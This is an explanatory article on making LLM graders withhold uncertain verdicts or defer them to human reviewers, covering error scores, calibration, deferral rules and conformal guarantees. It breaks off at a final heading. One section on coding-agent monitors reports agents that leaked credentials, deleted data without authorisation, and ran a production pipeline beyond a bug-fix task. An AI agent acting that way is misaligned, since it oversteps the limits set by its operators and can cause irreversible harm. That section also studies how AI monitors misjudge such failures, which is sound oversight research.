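Suppose a grader gives 1,000 verdicts, 150 of them wrong, and its operator can afford to withhold 200. The error score has an AUROC of 0.75, and its values for right and wrong verdicts follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The AUROC then determines how far apart the two distributions are:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the distance, in standard deviations, between the two averages, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An AUROC of 0.75 gives d = 0.95, so the distributions overlap heavily.

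The 200 verdicts with the highest scores include about 70 wrong ones and 130 right ones. Withholding them leaves about 80 errors among the 800 accepted verdicts, so the error rate falls from 15% to 10%. Withholding 200 verdicts at random would catch about 30 errors and leave the error rate at 15%.

The table shows other points on the same risk-coverage curve. The last column is for a score that ranks every wrong verdict above every right one.

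| Accepted | Errors withheld | Right verdicts withheld | Selective risk | Selective risk, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 900 | 44 | 56 | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| 800 | 71 | 129 | 9.9% | 0% |
| 500 | 119 | 381 | 6.2% | 0% |
| 200 | 143 | 657 | 3.3% | 0% |

Reducing the error rate to about 3% requires withholding four-fifths of the verdicts, and most of the withheld verdicts are right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance from a perfect ranking the selective-classification gap. Better scores can close only part of this gap, because some errors, such as those on texts that annotators label differently, cannot be predicted from the case itself.

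### When errors are rare

Now suppose the same kind of score, again with an AUROC of 0.75, is applied to 10,000 verdicts, of which only 200 are wrong. If the operator withholds 500, about 47 of those are wrong, fewer than one in ten. The error rate among accepted verdicts falls only from 2.0% to 1.6%.

The score catches almost five times as many errors here as a random selection of 500 verdicts would, compared with a little over twice as many in the first example. Most of its flags are still false alarms, because right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Someone checking the flagged verdicts would read about eleven for each error found, up from about three in the first example.

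Drug screening has the same problem. *Validating the validation* simulates a screen with 100 active compounds and 10,000 inactive ones. The two groups' scores are normally distributed, with means two standard deviations apart. The AUROC is about 0.92, yet only about 32 of the 100 highest-scoring compounds would be active. AUROC doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on how common positive cases are. For this reason, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* also reports average precision, which reflects how many of the highest-ranked cases are true positives.

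AUROC doesn't determine how many errors a flag will catch, even when the error rate is known. The table compares three scores that all have an AUROC of 0.75.

| How the score behaves | Errors caught, 200 of 1,000 withheld | Errors caught, 500 of 10,000 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal normal distributions | 71 | 47 |
| Half of the wrong verdicts score above all right ones, and the rest look like right ones | 85 | 104 |
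| Half of the right verdicts score below all wrong ones, and the rest look like wrong ones | 52 | 20 |

The second score might come from a probe that reliably detects one kind of mistake and misses every other kind. The third might come from a probe that recognises easy cases but can't find the errors among the hard ones. When errors are rare, the second score catches five times as many of them as the third. An operator therefore can't judge from AUROC alone whether a flag is good enough. They also need to know how common errors are, how many verdicts they can withhold, and how many errors the score catches when they withhold that many.

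Whether one correct flag in ten is acceptable depends on how much worse an error is than a withheld verdict. If the scores are calibrated, the last of the 500 withheld verdicts has about a 6% chance of being wrong. By Chow's rule, withholding that many makes sense if an error is at least 16 times as bad as a withheld verdict. In the first example, the last of the 200 has a 23% chance of being wrong, so an error needs to be only about four times as bad.

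### Summarising the curve

Researchers often reduce the risk-coverage curve to the area under it, known as AURC. For N verdicts sorted from the lowest error score to the highest,

AURC = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the error rate among the first i verdicts. Lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the selective risk to expect if someone picked the acceptance rate at random. The average accuracy that Mukherjee and Sitaram reported for judges that skip cases is one minus this area.

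The average weights confident errors heavily. A mistake on the most trusted verdict counts in every Rᵢ, while a mistake on the least trusted one counts only in the last. With ten verdicts, the first mistake adds 0.293 to the area and the second adds 0.010. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), who use AURC as a training reward in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, consider this weighting sensible because confident verdicts are the ones that remain as the cut-off gets stricter.

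As a result, AURC and AUROC can disagree about which score is better. Suppose three of ten verdicts are wrong, and two scores rank them differently:

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the three errors, most trusted first | 1, 9, 10 | 5, 6, 7 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Selective risk with 8 accepted | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Selective risk with 4 accepted | 25% | 0% |

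Score A is much better for someone who withholds two verdicts, and Score B for someone who withholds six. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises AURC for reacting so strongly to a single confident failure. It proposes averaging the number of accepted errors as a share of all verdicts instead, which gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

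where a is the grader's accuracy. This measure prefers Score A, at 0.115 to 0.135. However, it depends only on accuracy and AUROC, so it would rate the three scores in the previous table as equally good.

Comparing selective risk at the operator's intended acceptance rate avoids these problems. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between models trained to abstain, which have a fixed acceptance rate, and methods with an adjustable cut-off. It sets the cut-off so that both accept the same share of questions, then compares their error rates.

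### Fixed budgets and fixed thresholds

If an operator can withhold exactly 200 of 1,000 verdicts, they can sort the verdicts by error score and withhold the 200 with the highest scores. As with AUROC, only the order matters, so a recalibration that keeps the order does not change which verdicts the operator withholds.

Rabanser and Papernot found that a standard recalibration method made image classifiers' stated probabilities much more accurate but hardly narrowed the selective-classification gap, while averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks did narrow it. Recalibration that sorts scores into a few bins can even worsen the ranking of cases by confidence, because the choice among tied cases is then effectively random. They list small models that estimate confidence from a network's hidden representations among the methods that can improve the ranking, and a probe on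 a grader's hidden states is one such model.

A fixed threshold requires calibrated scores as well as a good ranking. In the 1,000-verdict example, if the scores are calibrated, withholding every verdict with an error score above 0.23 gives the same result as withholding the top 200. If the probe instead reported half the true chance of error for each verdict, the ranking would not change, and withholding the top 200 would still catch about 70 errors. But the 0.23 threshold would withhold only about 32 verdicts, 18 of them wrong, and the error rate among the rest would be 13.6% instead of 10%.

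Calibration lets an operator predict the effect of a cut-off before labelling any of the new verdicts. Luo and colleagues note that if confidence is perfectly calibrated, accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 keeps the error rate among them below 20%. An inequality in Hellman and Raviv's paper also limits the workload, because the share of verdicts withheld can't exceed the overall error rate divided by the cut-off for the chance of error. If a grader is wrong 2% of the time, an operator who withholds every verdict with at least a 10% chance of error will withhold at most 20% of all verdicts.

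Many operators have a budget for withheld verdicts but must decide on each verdict as it arrives, so they can't sort a complete list. They can instead set the threshold from recent scores, for example at the score that 5% of last week's verdicts exceeded. This doesn't require calibrated scores, but the number of withheld verdicts will miss the budget if this week's cases are different.

### Scores from coding-agent monitors

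*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measures both properties for 16 LLMs used as monitors. Apollo inserted failures such as leaked credentials and unauthorised deletions into 2,904 records of coding agents at work, and each monitor rated the severity of the failure from 1 to 10. These scores measure how serious a failure is, whereas an error score measures how likely a verdict is to be wrong. With either kind of score, an operator can review the 50 highest-scoring cases, which requires only a ranking, or review every case above a threshold, such as a severity of 8, which depends on the actual numbers.

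Apollo Research reports both rank correlation with a reference score and how far scores fall from it on average. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had a rank correlation of 0.89, yet their scores were off by an average of 0.96 and 1.00 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score harshly, while Claude models were more lenient. Adding or subtracting a constant wouldn't always correct these errors, because some monitors can score minor failures too high and serious ones too low. Asking the same monitor again barely improved most models' calibration, since it leaves a consistent bias in place.

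Two cases show how this affects a threshold. In one, an agent was asked to fix a bug and write tests but ran a full production pipeline, changing data in ways that were hard to reverse. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was public by design.

| Monitor | Production pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
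| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If every case scored 7 or higher were sent to a person, Opus 4.8 would flag neither case, even though it ranks them correctly. GPT-5.5 would flag both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag only the serious one. However, two cases chosen to illustrate disagreement are weak evidence of which monitor is best overall.

The reference scores came from a more elaborate set of LLMs that knew which failure had been inserted. These scores matched Apollo Research's own judgment in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand, but the results still measure agreement with those LLMs and may share their biases. Because the failures were inserted, their mix of severities also differs from real use, so the number of cases above a threshold in this dataset is a poor guide to how many reviews the same threshold would trigger in a company.

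### The withheld cases

Selective prediction doesn't determine who handles the withheld cases or how well they are handled. Badshah and colleagues describe their withheld cases as flagged for human review, but they say in a footnote that they excluded those cases without implementing any review. In the 1,000-verdict example, the 10% error rate covers only the 800 accepted verdicts. The other 200 cases still need verdicts if the grader is used to rank models or supply training rewards. Leaving them out could change the ranking because they are more likely to be hard cases.

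Chow's rule assigns the same penalty, K, to every withheld case, even though a person might settle one in seconds and get another wrong after an hour.

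## Handing cases to humans

Deferral means handing a case to a person, or to a stronger grader, because the expected result is better even after counting the cost. The rule compares two decision-makers on the same case:

defer if grader's expected loss > human's expected loss + cost of asking

Suppose a wrong verdict causes a loss C whoever gives it, and a review costs k. If the grader has a probability p_g of being wrong on the case and the human has a probability p_h, the rule becomes

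p_g − p_h > k / C

Chow's rule for withholding verdicts uses only p_g. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls the wider problem "learning to defer" and proves that it reduces to Chow's problem if the human has the same loss on every case. The fixed penalty K for withholding a verdict is then C·p_h + k. If people find some cases harder than others, no single K is right for all of them.

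### Hard for both, or only for the grader

Suppose a grader has a 40% chance of being wrong about each of two chatbot answers, and a review costs a tenth as much as an error. The first answers a vague question that people also struggle to interpret. The second depends on a company's refund policy, which the reviewer knows well but the grader has never had access to.

| | Vague question | Refund policy |
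|---|---|---|
| Grader's chance of error | 40% | 40% |
| Reviewer's chance of error | 38% | 5% |
| Reduction from asking | 2 points | 35 points |
| Reduction needed to cover the cost | 10 points | 10 points |
| Withholding on uncertainty | Withhold | Withhold |
| Deferral | Keep the verdict | Defer |

An accurate error score is the same for both cases, so any cut-off withholds both verdicts or neither. The deferral rule sends only the second case to the reviewer. It keeps the grader's verdict on the first, despite a 40% chance of error, because this reviewer would hardly improve it. An operator might prefer to drop that case or find a better-qualified reviewer.

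In a medical example from Madras and colleagues, a model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so it would normally pass possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) points out that a model may also need to pass on a case it is confident about, when the human has information that the model lacks, for instance because of privacy rules.

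A probe trained on verdict errors estimates only p_g, so even a perfect one would supply half of what the rule needs. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that, for AI agents that work through many steps, the chance of failure matters less than whether acting now would change the outcome.

### The 200 withheld verdicts

In the earlier example, 150 of 1,000 verdicts were wrong: about 70 of the 200 that the operator withheld and about 80 of the 800 accepted. If people decide the 200 withheld cases, the total number of errors depends on how accurate those people are.

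| Human accuracy on the 200 | Human errors | Total errors | Reviews per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 160 | None removed |
| 65% | 70 | 150 | None removed |
| 71% | 58 | 138 | 17 |
| 90% | 20 | 100 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 80 | 3 |

People are useful if they are more accurate than the grader on the withheld cases, where its accuracy is 65%, even if they don't match its overall accuracy of 85%. Their accuracy is slightly higher than the grader's on these cases, at 71%, so 200 reviews remove only about 12 errors.

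At that level of accuracy, 200 is also too many cases to defer. If people are wrong 29% of the time regardless of the error score, deferring a case helps only when the grader's chance of error is above 29%, which is true of about 126 of the 200. Deferring only those would leave about 135 errors, slightly fewer than before, with 74 fewer reviews.

People's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to which row applies. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) used a task about whether a confidentiality agreement supports a given statement, and its model mislabelled 237 of 2,091 test cases. People who saw only cases the model had got wrong had an F1 of 34.2%, far below what people had achieved in an earlier small study on the same task. Each correct human answer was still an improvement, because the model had got all of these cases wrong. With a real error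 score, people would also receive cases the model had got right, where they could introduce new mistakes.

Many reviews may also change nothing. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts checked the 40 answers in which a language model reported the lowest confidence and upheld 35. They also upheld all 24 answers in a random sample. Low confidence therefore pointed to the more doubtful answers, but the experts had to review an average of eight low-confidence answers to find each disagreement.

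### Training a deferral policy

Madras and colleagues train the model and the deferral decision on the loss of the whole system:

loss = Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × model's lossᵢ + sᵢ × (human's lossᵢ + cost)]

Here sᵢ is 1 if the system defers case i and 0 if it doesn't. During training, sᵢ is random, and the model learns the probability of deferral. The human's decisions are fixed data, so the model adapts to them.

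Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as an additional label. Their classifier has one output for each ordinary label and one for "defer", and its probabilities add up to 1. For a case with true label y, they minimise

loss = −log P(y) − [human right] × log P(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the human gave the correct label and 0 otherwise. The loss always rewards a high probability on the true label, but it rewards a high probability on "defer" only when the human is right.

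Suppose a case belongs to class A with probability 0.6 and class B with probability 0.4, and the human is right with probability 0.9. The loss is lowest when the outputs for A, B and "defer" are in the ratio 0.6 : 0.4 : 0.9. Dividing by the total, 1.9, gives 0.32 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.47 for "defer", so the system defers. If the human were right only half the time, the outputs would be 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the system would answer A. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss over all possible functions gives the optimal deferral rule when there is no penalty for asking the human, and they show how to add one.

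Training the classifier together with the rule for deferring to a human lets the classifier focus on cases that the human handles badly. But for a grader built on a large language model, that would mean retraining the grader. Post-hoc methods leave the grader unchanged and learn only when to defer.

One post-hoc method comes from Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, who studied small models that pass difficult cases to larger ones. With a human in place of the larger model, each training case gets one of three labels:

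- +1 if the human is right and the grader is wrong
- −1 if the grader is right and the human is wrong
- 0 if both are right or both are wrong

The average of this label over similar cases is p_g − p_h, the quantity the deferral rule uses. A regression predicts this difference from information available before anyone asks the human, and the system defers when the prediction exceeds the cost. Jitkrittum and colleagues used the first model's output probabilities as the regression's input. An operator who has already saved a grader's hidden states could use them to fit a linear probe to the same three-valued label.

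Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, arrive at the rule differently. They look for a reweighting of the data that gives a decision-maker a low loss without departing too far from the original distribution. In the simplest version, a case on which the expected loss is L gets a weight proportional to exp(−L/γ), where γ controls how strongly the weights respond to the loss. Dividing the grader's weight by the human's gives

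ratio ∝ exp(−(L_grader − L_human) / γ)

The ratio is small when the grader's expected loss is much higher than the human's. Deferring every case with a ratio below a cut-off therefore gives the same deferral rule. If the number of available reviewers changes, the operator can move the cut-off without retraining. Soen and colleagues recommend a related version that is easier to compute. In their experiments, it was competitive with existing methods and more robust to corrupted data.

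### The human labels

A deferral policy needs more labels than an error probe does. Mozannar and Sontag train on triples of a case, its true label and the expert's decision. Training a deferral policy on the 4,000 labelled pairs that Radharapu and colleagues used for their probe would also require a reviewer's verdict on each pair, or about 133 hours of work at two minutes per verdict.

The reviewer's verdict can't also serve as the reference. If it did, the reviewer would be right by definition, p_h would be zero for every case, and the policy would reduce to withholding on uncertainty. Learning to defer therefore requires a better reference than an ordinary reviewer, such as thorough tests for code or a panel of specialists.

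Several methods reduce the human labelling needed. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since research has found common patterns in human decision-making. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a small set of labels from each expert to predict where that expert would be right, then fills in the missing labels with those predictions, so any errors in the predictions carry over into the labels.

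*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train systems that choose among several experts with fewer expert queries. Standard training asks every expert about every training case. The new method asks at most one expert per case and prioritizes the questions on which the remaining candidate policies disagree most. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries. The reduction grows with the number of experts, so it might be smaller for an operator with one pool of interchangeable reviewers.

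### When the grader's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues also worked out when this training is unnecessary. Ranking cases by the first model's true chance of error is optimal if it gives the same order as ranking them by p_g − p_h. The simplest example is when the reviewer is equally accurate on every case.

The reviewer can also be worse on hard cases, as long as the grader's accuracy falls faster:

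| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's chance of error | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Reviewer's chance of error | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Gap | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |

The hard cases come first whether cases are ranked by the grader's error or by the gap between the grader's error and the reviewer's, so the operator needs only a good error score to choose which cases to defer. Deciding how many to defer also requires an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy.

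Handing over the cases where the first decision-maker has low confidence works poorly when the second is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a general image classifier with a larger one trained on all the dog images but only a small fraction of the others. Deferring on low confidence sent the specialist many images it classified poorly. Rules that accounted for the specialist's strengths sent it mainly dog images and did better. When the second classifier had been trained on all the images, those rules improved little on confidence alone.

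Confidence is also a poor guide to which cases to hand over when some labels are random. Both classifiers are then near chance on the affected images, but the first still passes them to the second because its confidence is low. For a grader, the equivalent would be a batch of questions with no settled answer. Sending these to reviewers could use up their time without improving any verdicts.

A learned rule can also do worse than confidence. In one of the dog experiments, where the specialist had seen 8% of the other images, a small network trained on the three-valued label fitted its training cases well but failed on new ones. If the reviewer's mistakes can't be predicted from the case, there is nothing extra to learn, and the best rule is close to plain confidence. Before training anything, an operator could measure reviewer and grader accuracy on a few hundred cases with different error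 scores. If the gap between the two accuracies grows steadily with the score, the simple rule is probably good enough, unless some kinds of case don't follow that pattern.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the most detailed test of having an automated grader defer to people. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote was the reference label.

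The grader was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google DeepMind had fine-tuned for fact-checking. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the grader's verdict and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the confidence. The experiment used this confidence to choose which sentences people checked, and it used no hidden states.

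In the first round, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without help, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 80.6%, although an appendix gives 84.7%. The grader was right on 87.7% of the sentences.

Jain and colleagues then used the human vote wherever the grader's confidence was 0.62 or lower, which applied to 280 sentences.

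| | Sentences | Grader | Human majority | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |

These figures imply that the grader made about 236 errors. The 280 low-confidence sentences, identified by agreement among samples, were 15% of the cases but contained 111 of the errors, or 47%. People made about 80 errors on the same sentences, so handing those sentences to them reduced the total from 236 to about 205. The improvement over the grader alone was statistically significant, but it took roughly 1,500 human ratings, or 50 for each error removed, if those sentences had the average number of ratings.

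This was possible because people's accuracy fell less than the grader's as confidence decreased, as in the example of easy, medium and hard cases. The result is also slightly inflated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. They report that a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the grader's.

### Showing people the grader's work

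The second round tested whether the grader could help people judge the sentences it was unsure about. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, saw different parts of its output. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, individual accuracy was 67.3% without help. It rose to 73.3% when people saw the search results and selected quotations without the grader's reasoning, verdict or confidence. No other form of help improved accuracy significantly.

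The advantage was clearer on sentences the grader judged correctly, where accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% with the evidence alone. On sentences the grader got wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Adding the grader's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% where the grader was right, but significantly lowered it where the grader was wrong. Showing just the verdict and confidence also led people to repeat the grader's mistakes. On cases selected because the grader is often wrong, the harm largely cancelled the benefit. Warning people that the information could be misleading didn't prevent this.

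Showing people one argument for each possible verdict didn't lead them into errors, but it didn't help them either. Jain and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they were right at least 80% of the time. The bonus didn't significantly change overall accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and people who saw the grader's reasoning and verdict still made mistakes by following them.

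Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only condition with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy on all 1,918 to 91.3%. Comparing this with 89.3% overstates what the evidence contributed, because people from earlier rounds could take part again and some had already practised the task.

By a later round, practice had raised reviewers' individual accuracy without help from 75.1% to 82.7% over all the sentences. Combining the grader with these more experienced reviewers gave 90.3% accuracy when they had no help and 90.5% when they saw the evidence, so the benefit of the evidence had almost disappeared. On the low-confidence sentences, showing reviewers everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. A deferral policy trained on the first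 round's ratings would have underestimated the reviewers' accuracy by the last round.

### No test with a probe

No published study appears to have used a probe on a grader's hidden states to send cases to live reviewers. Google DeepMind's experiment had live reviewers, but its signal took 50 runs per sentence. A probe that ranked errors equally well after one run would take far less compute. But it might select different sentences, which people might find easier or harder to review than those in the experiment. The probe's AUROC can't settle this, because it doesn't measure how well reviewers perform.

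Other recent work leaves the same gap. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) combined language models' assessments of 3,408 conference papers with human judgments on selected aspects. With human judgments on three of ten aspects, the average error came within 0.013 of that of a full human review, but those judgments were taken from past reviews. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, marked 21.7% of its test cases for human review. Its two models were right on only 39.7% and 33.8% of those cases. The router could therefore find cases that were hard for both models, but these figures don't show whether people would get them right.

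### Telling reviewers that a case was deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what happens when reviewers know why they have received a case. Their model looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and deferred the ones it was unsure about. Each of 198 people judged whether an animal was present in 80 deferred photographs. The model was right on exactly half of these photographs.

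People saw each photograph with no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction. Without a message, they were right 58.4% of the time. The note alone raised this to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people inferred the photographs were difficult and concentrated harder, but didn't test this.

Seeing the model's prediction, by contrast, made people less accurate. Averaged over the conditions with and without the note, they were right 57.8% of the time when they saw the prediction and 60.2% when they didn't. On photographs the model got wrong, showing only the prediction reduced their accuracy to 41.9%, compared with about 51% in the other three conditions. People were most likely to follow the model when they were unsure themselves.

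People also tended to be wrong on the same photographs as the model. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified, which is no better than guessing. A correct human answer is most valuable on the photographs the model misclassifies.

The deferral threshold was based on older labels, in which individual volunteers were 96.1% accurate. Those volunteers had labelled mostly easier photographs, with no model handling the easy ones first. In the experiment, accuracy dropped to about 60%, which overstates the problem because the experiment used different people and unusually difficult photographs. The drop still shows why an operator should measure reviewers' accuracy on the kind of cases they will receive.

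Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact effects would carry over to other datasets or to experts. Even so, in both their study and Google DeepMind's, reviewers of uncertain cases did better without seeing the AI's answer. This suggests asking reviewers to reach their own verdict before showing them the grader's, and giving them any useful evidence the grader has collected.

Every form of help in the Google DeepMind experiment made people slower, but evidence can also save time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met a set of legal requirements. An assistant that pointed to relevant passages improved accuracy by 6.0% and reduced the time per requirement by about 26%. The difference may be that finding a passage in a file is easier to speed up than checking a claim against the open web.

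### Limited reviewer time

Deferral could save reviewers a lot of time. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* estimates that reviewing all 2,091 of its contract cases would take 123 hours, compared with 14 hours for only the 237 that the model had mislabelled. The 14-hour figure assumes perfect selection, and with an imperfect error score, people would have to review more cases to find the same errors.

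A fixed limit on reviews has the same effect as raising the penalty for each review. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the best policy for any limit is the deferral rule with a suitable penalty. The operator should send reviewers the cases where the grader's chance of error most exceeds the reviewer's.

Suppose reviewers have time for 100 cases and must choose between two groups of that size. In the first, the grader is wrong 50% of the time and reviewers are wrong 45% of the time. In the second, the grader is wrong 30% of the time and reviewers 5%. Choosing the group with the most uncertain verdicts would send the first to review and remove about 5 errors. Reviewing the second group, where the gap between the grader's error rate and the reviewers' is larger, would remove about 25.

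People can also review only so many cases in a day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) caps the number of cases each reviewer gets in each batch, such as the cases from one working day, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still be impossible on a particular day.

When cases arrive continuously, each one sent for review delays those behind it. Suppose a reviewer completes an average of ten cases an hour. In the simplest queueing model, a case takes an average of 30 minutes from arrival to the end of its review if eight arrive each hour, and two hours if 9.5 do. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which models content moderation, therefore weighs the expected loss from trusting the AI on a post against the congestion that reviewing it would add. Whether a grader's verdict is worth reviewing may thus depend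 on how long the queue is.

Reviewers may decide for themselves to be more selective about which AI outputs they check as their backlog grows. They do so in the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), where they also check more when errors are serious or reviews are effective. An operator who assumes every deferred case gets reviewed could then overestimate how many errors people catch at busy times.

If reviewers label only the cases that the system defers, the operator can learn less about the grader's errors. When the grader is confidently wrong about some type of case, the system would rarely defer those cases, so reviewers would have few chances to catch the mistake. The operator can look for such errors by having reviewers also check a random sample of verdicts, including those the system would have accepted.

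## Conformal guarantees on accepted verdicts

If an operator accepts every verdict with an error score below 0.10, more than 10% of the accepted verdicts may be wrong, because the scores may be badly calibrated. With a conformal method, the operator instead runs the grader on a set of labelled cases, called the calibration set, counts the errors at each possible cut-off, and chooses a cut-off that leaves a margin for chance variation in that set. This gives a bound on the error rate without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed or how good the grader is. The approach grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book.

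The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new ones leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Drawing the calibration cases at random from the same stream as the new ones satisfies this requirement. The assumption fails if the cases change after calibration, or if another model has learned to produce answers that the grader wrongly approves.

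### The SCOPE rule

The obvious method is to take the loosest cut-off at which no more than 10% of the accepted calibration verdicts are wrong. This tends to be slightly too loose, because the operator has picked a cut-off where errors happened to be few. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, add a margin. For a target error rate α, their rule takes the loosest cut-off that satisfies

errors among accepted cases − α × number of accepted cases ≤ −1

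With α = 0.10, 100 accepted cases can include at most 9 errors, since 9 − 0.10 × 100 = −1. If there are no errors, at least 10 cases must be accepted. The table applies the rule to four cut-offs on an invented calibration set.

| Accepted cases | Errors | Errors − 0.1 × accepted | Meets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | No |
| 100 | 9 | −1 | Yes |
| 150 | 15 | 0 | No |

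The rule picks the cut-off that accepts 100 cases, even though a stricter one fails. If no cut-off qualifies, it withholds every verdict.

The −1 allows for one new case. Each accepted case adds 1 − α to the left-hand side if its verdict is wrong and −α if it is right, while a withheld case adds nothing. If α = 0.1, a new case adds at most 0.9. A calibration total of −1 then rises to at most −0.1, so the error rate among the accepted cases, including the new one, is still below 10%. Badshah and colleagues argue that the new case is equally likely to be any member of the enlarged set. On average it should therefore add less than zero, which would keep the error rate among accepted new verdicts at or below α.

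That last step has a gap, because exchangeability allows swapping the new case with a calibration case only if the cut-off stays the same. SCOPE fits the cut-off to the calibration cases alone, so a swap can change it.

Suppose the score is useless, the grader is wrong 20% of the time, and there are ten calibration cases. The rule accepts verdicts only if all ten calibration verdicts are right, which happens in 10.7% of draws. It then accepts new verdicts that are wrong 20% of the time, twice the target. Even with a large calibration set, a useless score with no ties has about a 16% chance of producing a cut-off that meets the rule by luck, although that cut-off would usually accept only a small share of cases. The theorem therefore doesn't hold in general, and the evidence for SCOPE is mainly experimental.

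### Entropy over both orders

SCOPE's error score comes from the judge's output. The judge names the better of two answers without writing any reasoning, once with the answers in each order. Badshah and colleagues average the two probabilities it gives to the first answer, call the result p̄, and compute the entropy:

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

The score is zero when the judge is certain and 0.693 when p̄ is 0.5. Suppose a judge gives an answer a probability of 0.95 when it appears first and 0.15 when it appears second. The average is 0.55 and the entropy is 0.688, close to the maximum. The first order alone would have given 0.199, making the judge look confident. A mistake that the judge makes confidently in both orders still gets a low score.

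Badshah and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 pairs from each of several benchmarks. They used half of the pairs for calibration and half for testing, and averaged over 1,000 random splits. These are the results on MT-Bench with a target of 10%:

| Judge | Error rate, all verdicts | AUROC of the entropy score | Acceptance rate | Error rate, accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 0.685 | 24.6% | 9.7% |
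| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 0.777 | 50.4% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 0.729 | 50.2% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 0.744 | 54.3% | 9.8% |

When Badshah and colleagues treated the judge's own probabilities as accurate and applied a cut-off to them, 18% to 25% of the accepted verdicts on MT-Bench were wrong.

They also report that SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as the obvious method without the margin. But the obvious method also used a different score, the judge's probability from a single order. With the same score, adding the margin by requiring −1 instead of 0 can only lower the acceptance rate, so the gain must come from the entropy score.

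Calibration requires a modest amount of labelling. With 200 calibration cases, the Llama judge accepted 49.9% of MT-Bench pairs, and with 1,000 it accepted 54.8%. At two minutes a label, labelling 200 cases takes less than seven hours.

SCOPE is less useful on harder material. On JudgeBench, where the two smaller Qwen judges were right on about 60% of pairs, it accepted only 2.3% and 11.4% of verdicts. The average error rates were 5.2% and 5.9%, but splits in which SCOPE accepted nothing appear to count as zero error, which lowers these averages.

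### A bound for most calibration sets

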